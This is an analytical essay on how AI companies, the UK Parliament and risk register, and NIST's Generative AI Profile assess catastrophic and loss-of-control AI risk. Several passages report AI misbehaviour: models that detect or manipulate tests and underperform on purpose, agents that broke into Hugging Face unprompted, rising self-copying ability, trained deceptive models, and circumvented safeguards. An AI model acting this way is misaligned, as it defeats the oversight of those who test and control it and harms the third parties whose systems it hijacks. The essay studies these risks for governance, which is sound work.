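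The reassurance depends on the test being accurate, and the most worrying models may be the hardest to test. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will keep meeting its own standard on misalignment, because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. For models that underperform on purpose, OpenAI's approach is to find a way round the deception or assume a cautious upper limit on what they can do. Assuming an upper limit is sensible, but someone has to estimate it without reliable test results.

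A precursor test also covers only the routes its designers thought of. A dictator with an obedient AI would not need it to deceive anyone. None of the four companies has a threshold specifically for seizure of power. Anthropic comes closest. For models that can fully automate research, it recommends controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from using the models to cause a catastrophe.

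### Promises to stop

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

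Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it is clearly in the lead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, which is the situation Anthropic fears most. In that case, it says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. These commitments do not include Amodei's promise in November that the company would stop if nobody could build AI safely.

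Anthropic has promised more openness in place of a rule that outsiders could have held it to. It will publish a risk report every three to six months, explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers, and admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if rival models are just as dangerous.

In April 2026, Meta changed the instruction at its highest threshold from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", though the old version also allowed development to resume once Meta had found adequate safeguards. Meta also made the threshold easier to reach. A model previously had to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, but now it can be enough for continued development to "substantially contribute" to one.

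Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI's wording is more cautious, saying that it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind similarly considers what other public models can do.

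There is a good argument for such clauses, since withholding a model achieves little if attackers can use an equivalent one. But if one company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a second can lower its safeguards to just above that level, and a third can cite both to justify doing the same. Each company adds little to the risk the others already pose, while the total risk is far higher than any of them would once have accepted.

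### Two outside assessments

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), from the organisation SaferAI, graded the twelve companies' frameworks that December against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria drew on risk-management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, which means that existing practices could close much of the gap.

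Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. A developer could say, for example, that it will tolerate at most a one in 100,000 chance per year that its models cause 1,000 deaths. Outsiders could then dispute the figure or notice if the company raised it. Companies instead use words such as "severe" and "acceptable", so they can decide afterwards what those words mean. Stelling and colleagues also found that plans for preventing loss of control mostly described research still to be done. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%.

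The low grades need context because nuclear power has had decades to develop its methods, and the team graded the companies against a standard that some of its members had helped write. The scores also measure whether a commitment appears on paper, not whether it is any good or whether the company keeps it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since revised their frameworks, so the ranking may no longer hold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of one of these revisions, welcomes the stronger security standard but finds the new governance section thin.

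*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) classified the framework's provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage or merely allow an action, using a method from the study of how objects make actions easier or harder. It also compared the framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk from the research literature. OpenAI gave priority to evaluating risks in only three of them, and the team found that the framework requested those evaluations but did not demand them.

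That verdict follows partly from the method. A company can ignore or rewrite any voluntary document, so it is hard to see how one could demand anything in this sense. Coggins and colleagues also found that OpenAI's chief executive, or a person he designates, appoints the Safety Advisory Group, decides its resources, can reject its advice and can act without consulting it. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. This finding is more informative than the verdict because OpenAI chose not to give its safety advisers a veto.

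Some of these promises now have legal force. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the one covered by this law, so the stricter promises in its Preparedness Framework presumably remain voluntary. The fines also give companies a reason to promise less, or to word their promises so loosely that nobody can prove a breach.

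## The United Kingdom: a parliamentary committee grades the apocalypse

In October 2023, a month after Anthropic published the first company safety framework, the British government published two papers on the dangers of AI. It wrote them for the first AI Safety Summit, which it was about to host at Bletchley Park.

The shorter paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, covers only about 18 months. Officials expected generative AI to make existing threats faster and larger more than to create new ones. They were most worried about fraud, cyber attacks and other digital crime, but thought AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025. They thought AI might help terrorists with planning and weapons, though terrorists would still need physical supplies. Officials did not discuss extinction, which is understandable over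 so short a period, and they left out military uses of AI. They warned of "significant potential for technological surprise" and admitted that governments would probably not know everything private companies were doing.

The Government Office for Science wrote the other paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which looks ahead to 2030 and draws on the views of more than 50 experts. The office found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if developers failed to align or control it, or if people misused it. Many experts thought this highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, an AI system would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control over critical systems and prevent people from switching it off.

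"Insufficient evidence to rule out" is a low standard. Hardly any evidence could rule out a threat from machines that nobody has built yet, so a minister can't use the finding to judge how much to worry. The three conditions are more useful, because researchers can at least test whether a model resists shutdown. The office also warned that many of the experts who expected human-level AI soon had a commercial interest in it, and that this was highly likely to influence what they said in private as well as in public.

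The office gave no probability of disaster. It wrote five scenarios for 2030, all made difficult so that officials could test their policies against them. In one, developers release autonomous agents in the late 2020s, and the agents hijack other people's data and computing power to finish their tasks. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face. The office roughly anticipated the danger but expected it to come later and from open-source developers.

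At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They mentioned problems of control but not extinction. The declaration has no legal force, and its signatories did not define "catastrophic". Three months later, a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, gave the word a numerical definition.

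### More than 1,000 deaths

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 expert witnesses and read over 900 pages of written evidence for its report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). It wanted to know what language models were likely to do over the next three years. Experts described the risks inconsistently, so the committee borrowed a scale from the 2023 National Risk Register.

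| Level | Economic damage | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | millions of pounds | 1–8 | 1–17 |
| Limited | tens of millions | 9–40 | 18–80 |
| Moderate | hundreds of millions | 41–200 | 81–400 |
| Significant | billions | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 |
| Catastrophic | tens of billions | over 1,000 | over 2,000 |

The WannaCry cyber attack of 2017 cost the National Health Service £92 million, so it would count as "limited" by cost. Terrorists killed 93 people in England and Wales in the 18 years to March 2021. To count as "catastrophic", an event would have to kill more than ten times as many people or do more than £10 billion of damage.

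The committee thought the immediate dangers, including cyber attacks, terrorism, synthetic images of child abuse and disinformation, would be minor to moderate. It also described three ways AI might cause a catastrophe. A model could help someone release a biological or chemical agent. Hackers could build tools that improve and partly copy themselves. A model that helps run the water or electricity supply could suddenly fail, and engineers might struggle to repair it because they could not trace the fault. The thresholds in company safety frameworks would probably miss this last danger, because they are based on dangerous abilities and a model can cause a power cut by performing badly.

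The committee treated existential risk, which it described as a global threat to human life, as a separate category beyond the scale. In its basic scenario, people put extremely intelligent AI into important systems to gain economic, political or military advantage, then gradually lose control of it. To illustrate the possible toll, the committee cited estimates of two to five billion deaths from a nuclear war between superpowers and more than seven billion from a biological extinction event. Its catastrophic category therefore ranges from an event about ten times as deadly as a bad train crash to one that kills many millions.

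Members concluded that a catastrophe was not likely within three years, but they could not rule it out. They thought it "almost certain" that no existential disaster would happen within three years and "highly likely" that none would within ten.

British government analysts use phrases like these to stand for ranges of probability, and the October 2023 paper on generative AI lists the ranges. "Almost certain" means 95–100%, and "highly likely" means 80–90%. If the committee used "highly likely" in this sense, it left a 10–20% chance of an existential disaster within a decade. But it also called the risk a "remote chance", which means 0–5% on the same scale. Members probably used at least one of the phrases loosely, since they sounded far less alarmed than a literal reading of "highly likely" would imply.

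The difference matters because Evan Hubinger of Anthropic caused an outcry when he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at roughly 10% or more. On the same scale, the experts who thought an existential threat "highly unlikely" in 2023 would also have meant a 10–20% chance.

The committee's conclusions were also firmer in the shorter versions. In the chapter on risk, members wrote that the likelihood of existential disaster remained a matter of debate and that the government had a duty to monitor all eventualities. In the executive summary, they called such concerns "exaggerated" and said the concerns must not distract policymakers. The UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future*, a web page for general readers, gives the shortest version, "A robot apocalypse is not likely."

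### What the witnesses knew

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records two computer scientists discussing extinction with the committee in September 2023. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of Cohere, which builds and sells language models, did not see a strong existential risk from them, or at least none that needed a national response like those to nuclear proliferation and climate change. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, largely agreed about the models of the time. He thought language models were not on the direct path to superintelligence, but were one part of what was needed to reach it.

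Russell thought the biggest ability AI still lacked was long-term planning in the real world. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, can plan 60 or more moves ahead. But a robot may have to send a command to its motors every millisecond, so 60 steps would cover less than a tenth of a second. People manage because they plan at a high level first. They decide to attend a committee meeting before they decide which foot to move. Russell said AI that could plan this way would be far more useful and far more dangerous. Some of his colleagues thought there might be as little as five years to work out what to do. He was more cautious, but could not say with certainty that there would be more than 20.

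That is weak support for a confident ten-year forecast. Blunsom's evidence was more reassuring, but it concerned language models, whereas the committee's conclusion covers existential risk in general. AI systems have also become better at planning since then. OpenAI's agents took several steps to break into Hugging Face. Overcoming the resistance of governments and armies would be far harder, but carrying out a plan with several stages is the kind of ability Russell said was missing.

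Russell also warned that, even without superintelligence, AI systems that talk to hundreds of millions of people might gradually make Western countries and China more hostile to each other until a nuclear war broke out, without anyone knowing why. Lord Griffiths replied that Russell had said all this with a smile, and that it "frightened the life out of me".

Other witnesses gave the committee less evidence. Owen Larter of Microsoft expected a "further maturation of AI safety" in the coming years. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute said that current abilities were "meaningfully different" from those an existential threat would require. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement that May, said it was working on tests for dangerous capabilities but that scientific measurement of the risks was "still nascent".

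The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, confirmed that there were no agreed warning indicators for an AI catastrophe, though she said those for pandemics were well understood. The committee called the lack of agreed indicators an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the government's new AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment, as an immediate priority, of how AI might become catastrophic and what the warning signs would be. It also wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, because it thought relying on voluntary promises from a few companies would be naïve.

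The blind spot weakens the committee's forecast. If nobody has agreed on what warning signs would precede a catastrophe, it is not very reassuring that nobody has seen any. The committee's claim that there is "no cause for panic" would have been more convincing if it had listed what would justify panic.

Russell wanted a much stricter system, like the one for nuclear power. A company that wants to build a reactor must first show the regulator that its design will almost never fail, and he gave one failure in 10 million years as an example of the standard. He did not think AI developers could guarantee even that a model would not copy itself. He thought governments should set the safety requirements and leave developers to meet them, even if none can do so yet. Such a rule might in practice ban the most capable models and lose any good they would have done, though Russell would presumably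 answer that a reactor that can't be shown to be safe doesn't get built either.

### The forecasts in December 2026

The committee's three-year forecasts run to February 2027. They have held so far, since no AI system is known to have caused a disaster in Britain on the scale the committee called catastrophic. The officials' forecasts in the October 2023 paper were also accurate, at least on cyber attacks up to the end of 2025, where they were close to the findings of Bengio and colleagues.

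But three quiet years are weak evidence that the committee judged the danger correctly. Suppose one forecaster had put the chance of a catastrophe in this period at 5% and another at 30%, and a reader thought each equally likely to be right. A quiet period was 95% likely if the first forecaster was right and 70% likely if the second was. The quiet period should therefore raise the reader's confidence in the first forecaster only from 50% to 95/(95 + 70), or about 58%.

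AI's abilities have changed far more than the number of deaths it has caused. In 2023 Chris Anley of NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, told the committee that language models gave attackers a small gain in efficiency and capability. In April 2026 two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that this was no longer true. They wrote that new models were becoming able to find weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them, work that had "previously required rare expertise". That August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber attack.

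The committee had said that it could not rule out sudden leaps in ability, so none of this contradicts its report. But its ten-year forecast, which runs until early 2034, now looks less secure, because members based it partly on what the models of 2023 could not do. They also hoped that concern about existential risk would decline as people understood the technology better, but concern seems to have grown among the people who build it.

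### A 10% chance on the National Risk Register

The committee used the register's scale of harm but did not work out where an AI disaster would fall on the register's scale of likelihood. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within ten years. The register uses a five-year period for risks that nobody causes on purpose. If the risk is the same every year, humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for ten years. Its chance of avoiding one for five years is the square root of 0.9, or about 94.9%, so the five-year risk is about 5.1%.

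The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives any likelihood from 5% to 25% a score of four out of five. Extinction would score five for impact. Two risks in the current register have this combination, a pandemic and a failure of the water supply. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters*, from the BCI, a professional body for emergency planners, identifies them as the register's most severe risks. On this assumption, AI would rank alongside them at the top of the register.

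The result depends heavily on the assumption, as a few alternatives show.

| Assumed risk of existential catastrophe | Chance within the register's period | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% over ten years | 10.6% | 4 |
| 10% over ten years | 5.1% | 4 |
| 10% over ten years, but none in the first three | 3.0% | 3 |
| 10% over ten years, all from deliberate attacks | 2.1% | 3 |
| 10% over thirty years, the low end of Hinton's usual range | 1.7% | 3 |
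| 0.38% by 2100, the superforecasters' median in 2022 | 0.02% | 1 |

The fourth figure is lower because the register assesses malicious risks over two years. The third is probably more realistic than a constant rate, at least for loss of control, since most people who fear it expect it to come from systems more capable than today's. Even so, a likelihood of three with an impact of five would put AI among the most serious risks in the register, because few entries score five for impact. The superforecasters' estimate would give AI the lowest likelihood score.

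The government leaves AI off this grid. It divides risks into acute ones, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, and chronic ones, which erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. It classes AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. In July 2025 it published a separate document on 26 chronic risks, the Chronic Risks Analysis. The entry on the dominance of technology companies, for example, describes evidence, vulnerabilities and possible futures but has no score for likelihood or impact.

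"Chronic" describes people slowly losing their jobs and influence to AI, a danger that company frameworks tend to leave out, better than it describes a sudden takeover, which those frameworks try to anticipate. The committee had noted that AI could be both a chronic and an acute risk. The government partly allows for this by requiring officials responsible for each acute risk to show how chronic risks such as AI could make it worse. A plague designed with AI could therefore come under the existing entries for pandemics or biological attack. Loss of control has no obvious entry, because the threat would come from the AI itself.

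In February 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government keeps all the register's risks under review and that it already covered AI as a chronic risk. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out that July. The new entries officials highlight in the guide include digital failures, a cyber attack on water infrastructure and interference in democracy, but not loss of control.

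Officials could reasonably argue for leaving extinction out of the register. It is written for emergency planners, its scenarios exclude highly unlikely extremes, and a local council can't do much to prepare for the end of humanity. But planners could prepare for a milder scenario, such as AI agents that spread across the internet and disable services for weeks. Amodei has warned of something similar, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If a tenth of that damage fell on Britain, it could reach the catastrophic level.

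### The government's reply and the new institute

Donelan (2024), then the technology secretary, sent the government's reply to the committee in April 2024. She said that a team in her department was developing an AI Risk Register to cover catastrophic and immediate risks, and was trying to keep it consistent with the national risk assessment, as the committee had asked. But she gave no figures when she defined catastrophic risks as those that could lead to "widespread and extreme impacts", which leaves officials more room to decide what counts. The government would not "rush to regulate" before it understood the risks, although it accepted that the most capable systems would eventually need binding rules.

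The committee had also called regulatory capture a real and growing risk. Unlike Andreessen, it worried about both closed and open model developers, because each group wanted rules that suited it. It noted that some organisations might gain from emphasising the risks and others from playing them down. It asked the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy and to strengthen safeguards against capture in the department and the AI Safety Institute.

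In a second letter, in May, Donelan (2024) answered that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". Staff joining its research unit already had to declare conflicts of interest. This answers only part of the worry, because she also said the institute would provide "foundational insights" for the government's approach, and whoever decides what to measure has some influence over what the government regulates. Some of its researchers came from leading AI companies, which was probably hard to avoid because few other people knew how to test frontier models. The UK government's Chronic Risks Analysis has since warned of a cruder form of pressure, in which dominant technology companies could threaten to relocate unless governments offer them low taxes and less regulation.

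Peers debated the report in November 2024, after a change of government. The House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records that the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, welcomed progress on the risk register but still asked for early warning indicators. Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat peer, criticised the committee's assurance that there was no cause for panic. The science minister, Vallance, promised binding requirements for the few companies building the most advanced models.

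In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The committee had wanted more attention to immediate security threats, but had also asked for better assessments of bias and discrimination.

The institute kept working on loss of control under its new name. In December 2025 it reported that leading models' success rate on tests of the skills needed to copy themselves had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. The tests were simplified, and the institute did not think models were likely to copy themselves in real conditions. Still, Russell had chosen self-copying two years earlier as his example of something developers could not guarantee their systems would avoid. The institute also found ways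 round the safeguards of every system it tested, although this took its experts far longer with some newer models.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio leads, grew out of the Bletchley summit and has the institute's support. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues found early signs of some of the abilities that loss of control would require, but judged that AI systems did not yet have them. Models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss. Experts still disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was, and the report did not settle on a probability. Its findings are less quotable than the committee's verdicts, but governments can use them to check which of the missing abilities have since appeared.

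The Government Office for Science revised its scenarios in June 2026. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) states that the most advanced systems had gone from laboratory curiosities to beginning to reshape the world. According to the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the scenarios range from slower progress than expected to a rapid take-off that brings strong growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks".

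The director general of MI5, the domestic security service that normally deals with spies and terrorists, has also warned of "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might evade human control. A parliamentary question about whether advanced AI would remain safe and controllable cited this warning, and a House of Lords Library briefing on autonomous AI gives the background to the question.

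## The US Generative AI Profile: speculative risks left out

In July 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the US Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards, published voluntary guidance titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). Most people call it by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile, or by its number, AI 600-1. NIST left speculative risks out of the profile because it had too little evidence to include them. British officials had kept existential risk in their October 2023 paper because they had too little evidence to rule it out.

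### From twelve risks to a list of actions

The profile supplements NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which Congress requested in 2020 and which gives voluntary guidance on all kinds of AI. The framework divides risk management into four functions. An organisation governs its AI by deciding who is responsible and how much risk to accept. It then maps what could go wrong in a particular setting, measures those risks and manages them. A profile applies these functions to one technology or industry. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a profile on generative AI, and NIST wrote it with help from a public working group.

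The group worked on only four considerations: governance, content provenance (tracing where a text or image came from), testing before release and disclosure of incidents. NIST explains that this is why most of its suggested actions concern these four. All four suit a company selling a product. Governance and testing would also matter for a much more dangerous system, but none of the four is specifically about keeping such a system under control. The profile also leaves out military AI. The Future of Life Institute had asked NIST to cover it, arguing that it has some of the greatest potential for catastrophe, but the executive order exempted military and national security systems from most of its provisions.

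NIST lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. In a footnote, it suggests how an organisation might group them, with data privacy in every group.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Faults in the technology | confabulation (confident false statements); dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; harmful bias and homogenisation; unvetted data, models or software from suppliers |
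| Misuse by people | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities; information security; information integrity; obscene or abusive content; human-AI configuration; data privacy |
| Effects on society | environmental impacts; intellectual property; data privacy |

Each suggested action has a code that ties it to part of the parent framework, and tags for the risks it addresses. Action GV-1.3-003, for example, belongs to "govern" and has tags for CBRN and information security. Under this action, a developer writes a test plan before building a highly capable model, then checks periodically whether the model "may misuse" weapons information or hacking abilities. (The wording makes the model the one misusing them, which is probably a slip.) Nearby actions include setting minimum standards for approving a release and involving national security experts. This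 is close to what the frontier companies do with capability thresholds, except that NIST leaves each organisation to choose its own.

### The evidence rule

In one sentence, NIST limits the profile to risks with an "existing empirical evidence base at the time this profile was written". It excludes, for example, "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI [generative AI] systems".

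NIST doesn't mention extinction there, but it is hard to see how it could pass such a test. Neither extinction nor loss of control is among the twelve risks. Officially, the omission is a postponement, because NIST says future updates may include more risks as evidence appears. But it doesn't say how much evidence would be enough or set a date for looking again.

NIST added the sentence late, as the corresponding paragraph in the April 2024 draft, released under the same title, does not contain it. In the draft, the entry on human-AI configuration also covered misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. It cited an experiment, led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in which researchers taught a model to deceive and standard safety methods then failed to correct it. By July the entry covered only people's attitudes to AI, such as trusting it too much, avoiding it unnecessarily or becoming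 emotionally attached to it. NIST also removed "loss of individual agency", which the draft had given as an example of harm that builds up over a long period.

NIST had therefore already cited some evidence about deceptive AI. It may have decided that this evidence was too weak, which would be defensible, since researchers who train a model to deceive learn little about whether deception would arise by accident. But NIST was more lenient with weapons. The CBRN entry opens with "In the future", and NIST concedes that some of the abilities it describes are beyond existing tools. If NIST had applied its evidence rule strictly, it would have excluded much of that entry too.

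The most likely explanation is that chemical and biological weapons have killed people without AI, so researchers can ask whether AI makes an attack easier. Offensive cyber use, which NIST covers in its entry on information security, has a similar baseline, but loss of control does not. NIST cites reports that language models can already find some software flaws and write code to exploit them, and it worries about what "sophisticated threat actors" might do with such help. The attackers it describes are people, but no person was using OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face when the agents broke into it in 2026, so that incident fits poorly under a heading about misuse.

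NIST applies a similar standard to whistleblowers. It suggests protecting staff who report that their organisation poses a "specific and empirically well-substantiated negative risk to public safety". An employee who reported missing safeguards against weapons misuse might well qualify, but Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over what future models might do, would find it much harder to meet the standard.

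Some of the actions NIST recommends for other reasons would still help with loss of control. For example, it wants organisations to be able to deactivate their systems when necessary, which is useful whatever has gone wrong.

### "Minimal assistance"

In the CBRN entry, NIST reports that language models gave people planning a biological attack "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries", citing studies that included work by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND. It concludes that the models in those studies did not substantially raise the likelihood of an attack. Making and using a biological or chemical agent would still take expertise, materials and infrastructure. NIST adds that the effect of AI depends on what is stopping attackers. A better chatbot could help them a great deal if they mostly lack information, but much less if they mostly lack a laboratory.

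The draft made the same comparison with search engines but concluded more bluntly that current language models "do not have the capability to plan a biological weapons attack". NIST was right to drop that claim, because the comparison shows how much a model adds to a search engine, not whether it could plan an attack.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies pandemics and biological weapons, found the same research more worrying. In comments on the draft in June 2024, it pointed out that experts with access to GPT-4 in OpenAI's study had scored higher for accuracy on all five measures of attack planning. The differences were not statistically significant, meaning chance could plausibly explain them. But a small study can easily miss a real effect, so the lack of significance does not show that GPT-4 made no difference.

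If GPT-4 had been useless and the five measures were independent, the group using it would have led on all five only about one time in 32. But the same people produced all five scores, so the measures were not independent, and a group that happened to have slightly better planners could lead on every one. The result is at most a hint that GPT-4 helped. The Center took it as a reason to expect more help from future models, while NIST used the research to describe the models of the time. Both readings are reasonable, but a developer planning its next model needs to consider the Center's reading.

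The Center also noted that nobody had tested models trained specifically on relevant biological data, or language models combined with biological design tools, which are specialised AI systems trained on scientific data. Laboratory work was also becoming more automated, so an attacker's lack of practical skill might matter less.

It objected to the draft's heading, "CBRN Information", as both too broad and too narrow. The heading covered general facts about anthrax, which add little danger, but left out an automated laboratory that made a pathogen from scratch, which would be extremely dangerous even if it gave its user no information. NIST changed the heading to "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and added design capabilities to the definition. The Center had also suggested separating the four kinds of weapon, arguing that biological design tools were advancing much faster than nuclear ones,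 but NIST did not do so.

The Center's other complaint was that the draft relied on keeping dangerous material out of training data. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, other people can retrain it. The Center cited researchers who had removed one model's safeguards with about $200 of computing. It wanted precautions at every stage, from before training to after release, and the final profile suggests evaluating dangerous capabilities before and after release.

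Evidence since then favours the Center. On the harmless stand-in tasks that Bengio and colleagues described in February 2026, newer models without the relevant safeguards gave novices substantial help, and one model beat most virology experts. "Minimal assistance" is no longer a fair summary of the research, but NIST has not updated it.

On 24 November 2026, NIST asked for comments in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on draft guidance for evaluating uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using AI. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the US administration's name for all AI since September 2026.) Comments are due by 22 February 2027.

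### The parent framework's rule on stopping

NIST had taken catastrophe more seriously in the parent framework. The opening chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), gives three examples of unacceptable risk: significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or "catastrophic risks are present". In these cases, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk well enough. Catastrophic risk is listed separately, so it can be a reason to stop even if no harm has occurred or is imminent. The chapter also includes a warning that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is high or low.

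Researchers had been working on guidance for such cases before the framework came out. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote about managing catastrophic AI risks because NIST had seen a need to turn broad principles into practical steps. (The Hendrycks in question is Dan Hendrycks, who went on to organise the 2023 extinction statement.)

The profile repeats the three examples almost word for word, but replaces "catastrophic risks are present" with "large-scale risks could occur". The new wording is arguably broader, because it covers possible risks as well as present ones, though the advice attached to it is weaker. NIST suggests that organisations re-evaluate how much risk they tolerate and, in a separate action, that they "devise a plan to halt" a system with unacceptable risks, which is less than telling them to halt it.

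The parent framework still applies to generative AI, so an organisation that follows both documents should stop when it finds a catastrophic risk. But apart from weapons and cyber attacks, the profile gives little guidance on what a catastrophe from generative AI might look like or which signs to watch for, so an organisation may not recognise the risk. NIST also declines to say how much risk is too much. A developer that put the chance of disaster at 1% could therefore decide that no catastrophic risk was "present" without breaching any NIST threshold.

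### Is the evidence rule a good one?

The best argument for the rule is that people have to use the document. Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, a law firm's summary of the draft, counted more than 400 possible actions. NIST had marked some parts as "foundational", but Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024), in *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, complained that this still left several hundred foundational actions. A hospital that buys a chatbot to summarise patients' notes can check whether it invents diagnoses, but not whether a later model will escape human control. An entry on that risk would use up staff time without making any patient safer.

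Requiring evidence also gives outsiders something to check, much as Andreessen wanted when he asked for a testable hypothesis. It limits the influence over the list of companies that might gain from exaggerating AI's power, a problem the British government had noticed among its own experts.

Being checkable matters more if the guidance is used in court. *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), by another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, suggests that companies that adopt the profile's practices may be able to cite them in their defence against negligence claims. A court can judge whether a company tested for invented diagnoses more easily than whether it gave enough thought to catastrophe. But a developer could also argue that it had dealt with every risk on the government's list, and that loss of control was not on it.

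A usable document can still cover future risks, however. Murray and colleagues, who work with GovAI, wanted the document to be easier to use and also to cover more. They proposed separating core actions from the rest and sorting them by how experienced an organisation is at managing risk. They also asked NIST to add six risks, including loss of control, accidents, and persuasion and deception. Developers would need a policy for catastrophic risks, with a commitment to pause if their safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. NIST could have addressed such advice only to the few companies that build frontier models, so that the hospital wouldn't have to deal with it. The Center for Health Security similarly suggested that work on biological risks start with the dangers that could cause a pandemic instead of assessing every possible misuse.

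Murray and colleagues had also asked NIST to state the scope of its list, including how far into the future it extended. The evidence rule does this, but the scope is hardly the one they wanted.

The rule's most serious weakness is that evidence of some harms would come too late to be useful. The first cases of a harm such as biased hiring software hurt people, but officials can study them and improve the guidance before most of the damage is done. If people permanently lost control of AI, officials would have no later chance to apply what they learned. The rule can protect people from such a disaster only if NIST accepts evidence from smaller failures and acts on it quickly.

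NIST has not said whether smaller failures count, and by December 2026 it had not updated the profile for more than 28 months. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of task AI agents can finish alone was doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown sixteenfold since the last update. A system that was speculative when NIST wrote the rule may now be on the market.

A better rule would require evidence about the steps that lead to a disaster, as the companies' own frameworks do. NIST could list loss of control based on tests for deception or resistance to shutdown, while admitting that nobody knows how likely the disaster itself is. Hubinger's experiment would have provided modest initial evidence. The European Union listed loss of control as a risk even though it had not yet happened.

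### What NIST has done since

On its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, NIST still lists the July 2024 profile and says the parent framework "is being revised". The Trump administration had told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. No revised version had appeared by early December 2026.

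If NIST made the same changes to the profile, they would affect its entries on information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts, which all have plenty of evidence behind them. NIST's examples include a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market, and image generators that show too few women when a user asks for pictures of chief executives. Even if NIST listed a risk because of the evidence for it, a later government can still remove it for other reasons.

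Most of NIST's newer work concerns cybersecurity, AI agents and critical infrastructure. In April 2026 it published a concept note for a profile to help operators of critical infrastructure use AI safely. KPMG (2026) describes a preliminary draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, and thinks regulators might use it as a benchmark even though it is voluntary. In November NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI agents and ways to limit them.

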